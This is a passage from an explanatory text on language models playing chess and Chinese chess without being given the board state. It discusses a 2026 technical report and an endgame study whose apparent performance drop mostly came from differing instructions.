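These models date from 2025. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer system that continues games from a list of opening moves and never receives a board, a FEN or a list of legal moves. Its four sample games, against three unnamed leading models and an expert-strength version of Stockfish, all end in checkmate. They show that a system can play this way, but because the games were selected, they can't be used to estimate its error rate.

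Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, tested 12 models on 119 Chinese chess endgames, which the models had to win against a strong engine within 40 plies. The models either received the board, the FEN and the legal moves after every ply or saw the board only at the start. Without the updates, the average win rate fell from 4.15 to 1.82 per cent, and the share of games lost through invalid or missing moves rose from 2.7 to 27.6 per cent.

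But the instructions also differed. In the setting without the board, they wrongly said that giving check three times in a row loses, although many of these endgames require a series of checks. Chai and colleagues therefore ran a further test on two of the models with the same instructions throughout, using endgames that each had won before:

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
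| Board after every ply, with commands to view it and try out moves | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Board only at the start, without these commands | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original setting without the board | 20.0% | 9.5% |

With the same instructions, Gemini won four fewer games out of 60 without the board and the commands, and GPT-5.5 won one fewer out of 63. Most of the original drop therefore had some other cause. Tracking was also easier than it would be from squares alone, because each message in the original setting named the piece that had moved, as annotated notation does.
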